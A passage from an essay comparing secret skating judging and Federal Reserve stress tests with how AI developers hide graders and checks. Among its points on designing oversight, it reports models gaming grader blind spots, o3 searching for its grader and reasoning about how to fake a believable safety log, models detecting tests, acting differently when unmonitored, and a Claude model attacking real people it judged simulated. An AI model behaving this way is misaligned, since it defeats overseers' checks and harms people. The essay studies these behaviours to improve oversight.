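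Withholding judges' names or reasons may change their decisions as well as how well people can predict them. Judges who must speak as one institution may compromise more, which is partly why some courts chose the practice. Stiglitz wants courts to keep giving reasons and to aim for moderate predictability rather than the lowest possible level. Publishing reasons without names lets people learn what the law requires while making it harder to learn how individual judges differ. But it also makes a judge's bias harder to notice, which can be a problem, as figure skating shows.

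### The skating judges who became anonymous

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French skating judge said she had been under pressure to vote for the Russian pair, apparently as part of a vote-trading deal. The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge gave which mark. This was meant to make such deals harder to enforce, since neither side could check whether the other had kept its promise.

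According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002, before judges' marks became anonymous, with 23 from 2002 to 2004, after the change. He could still measure favouritism because the countries represented on each panel were public. If judges favour their own country, skaters should do better when the panel includes a judge from home. This advantage did not shrink under anonymity, and if anything it grew.

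The skating union changed other things at the same time, including how it combined the judges' marks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy. But secrecy didn't solve the problem, and while it may have made deals harder to enforce, it also protected biased judges from scrutiny by journalists, fans and statisticians. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's marks again, and the union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

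The union could have hidden the marks from national federations and still let an independent committee see them. Similarly, a developer can hide a grader's past verdicts from the model but keep a full record for auditors, who can look for the grader's biases.

### The bank tests that became public

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. These stress tests help determine how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends to the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio. If the ratio would fall from 12 to 9.5 percent and the dividends are worth 0.5 percent, the bank needs a buffer of 3 percent on top of its minimum.

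The Fed used to publish the recession scenario before each test but kept many details of its models secret. If a model underestimates losses on one kind of loan, a bank that knows this can make more of those loans and look safer than it is. In 2017 the Fed also warned that banks with full access to the models might all buy similar assets and then get into trouble at the same time.

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), identify a drawback of secrecy. A bank that doesn't know the regulator's model may avoid useful lending because it is afraid of failing the test. The regulator can encourage lending by making the test easier, but in some cases it does better to reveal part of the model, for example if a shortage of capital wouldn't do too much damage.

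The largest banks had long wanted more openness. Hintze (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the secret models produced volatile results. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board proposed to publish full documentation of its models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It argued that banks could then plan their capital further ahead and lend more to households and businesses.

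The Federal Reserve Board (2026) voted in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. On 30 September it adopted the reforms by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Wallstreetcn).

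Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the reforms would seriously weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wanted the Fed to stop using stress tests to set capital requirements and instead use them more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. His proposal would reduce gaming in another way, because a bank has less reason to game a test that doesn't affect how much capital it must hold.

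Some of the changes may limit gaming even though the models are public. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a bank can't do well by preparing for only one. The 2025 proposal also changed the date of the accounts on which the Fed runs the test. If that date falls before the scenarios come out, a bank can't game the test by rearranging its loans after reading them. But the models are likely to change more slowly than the scenarios, so banks can still adapt over several years to risks the models miss, though it is too early to know how many will.

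### Secrets that leak through the score

AI developers often test models on questions they kept out of the training data, and many don't disclose how their graders work. This can hide a good deal from a model that takes a test only once, but a model in training gets some information about the grader from each score.

Suppose the overseer in the skipped-check example always skips the same place but keeps it secret. An agent that tries ten shortcuts in each of the five places will on average get nine past the overseer in the skipped place and one in each of the others. Those fifty verdicts are nearly always enough to find the skipped place, and a model in training gets many thousands.

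If an overseer randomly chooses which check to skip for each new piece of work, a shortcut is equally likely to pass wherever the agent puts it, and past verdicts won't help the agent guess. But an agent can learn a fixed blind spot from past verdicts. Developers can change which work they inspect much more easily than what their graders fail to notice, so hiding a grader's permanent weaknesses only delays the problem.

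Hidden criteria can also make models speculate about how they are graded. In OpenAI's study of metagaming, o3 searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on. In the test about falsifying safety logs, it guessed that its score might depend on how believable its answer was, or on certain keywords. A model that acted on the first guess would write a more convincing false log.

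A model can also recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will do well by obeying every instruction, including dangerous ones. Such mistakes were associated with worse behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's study, so keeping a test's purpose secret may make a model look worse than it is. If the developer trains on the results, secrecy may also teach the model the wrong lesson.

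### Publishing what the model should do

A developer can reduce this kind of guessing by publishing its standard. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

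Broad values may be harder to game than detailed rules. Ederer and colleagues mention a similar argument that vague tax rules are harder to exploit because they don't show people exactly what is allowed. But two graders may apply a broad value differently, which makes it harder for a model to learn what the developer wants.

A public standard also helps users and researchers, who can compare a model's behavior with what the developer said it should do. Auditors who can see the grader's verdicts can check them against the same standard. If the standard were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a strange answer was a mistake or what the developer intended.

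But a published standard won't do much if the grader rewards something else. Late versions of o3 tended to act on their beliefs about the grader even when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. OpenAI's researchers also warn that a model that misjudges what a training task rewards may more easily learn to correct its guess than to follow the Model Spec for its own sake. So the developer has to check regularly that its graders reward what the standard requires.

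### Hiding the moment of checking

Overseers can give honest agents what they need by publishing the standard, and still hide when they will check, since that information mainly helps cheats. In the skipped-check example, the overseer can even announce that it skips one check in five at random, because knowing the odds doesn't help the agent choose where to put the shortcut.

Tests are harder to hide from an AI model. During alignment evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in one, so a developer can't assume that a staged scenario will pass for real work. Making scenarios more realistic is also risky, because a model that has seen many lifelike tests has more reason to think that a real situation is a test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people after arguing that they were simulated. Factory inspections don't create this confusion, because the inspector visits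 a real factory.

Developers can inspect real work after the model has finished it, choosing at random which tasks a reviewer will read. The model can't find any sign of the inspection while it works, because no one has chosen the tasks yet. The developer can truthfully tell the model what standard the reviewer will apply and how likely a review is.

Random checks have to cover every kind of task. OpenAI's researchers describe a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that its actions probably won't be recorded. If it is right, it can misbehave on that work without being caught. They also point out that developers tend to turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve the model on those. If the developer never checks some kinds of work, this process could favour models that behave well everywhere else.

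Reviewing work afterwards is also too late for damage that nobody can undo, such as leaking a password or deleting the only copy of a database. The developer needs to check those actions every time, before they take effect. This makes the checks predictable to the model, so they have to work without surprise.
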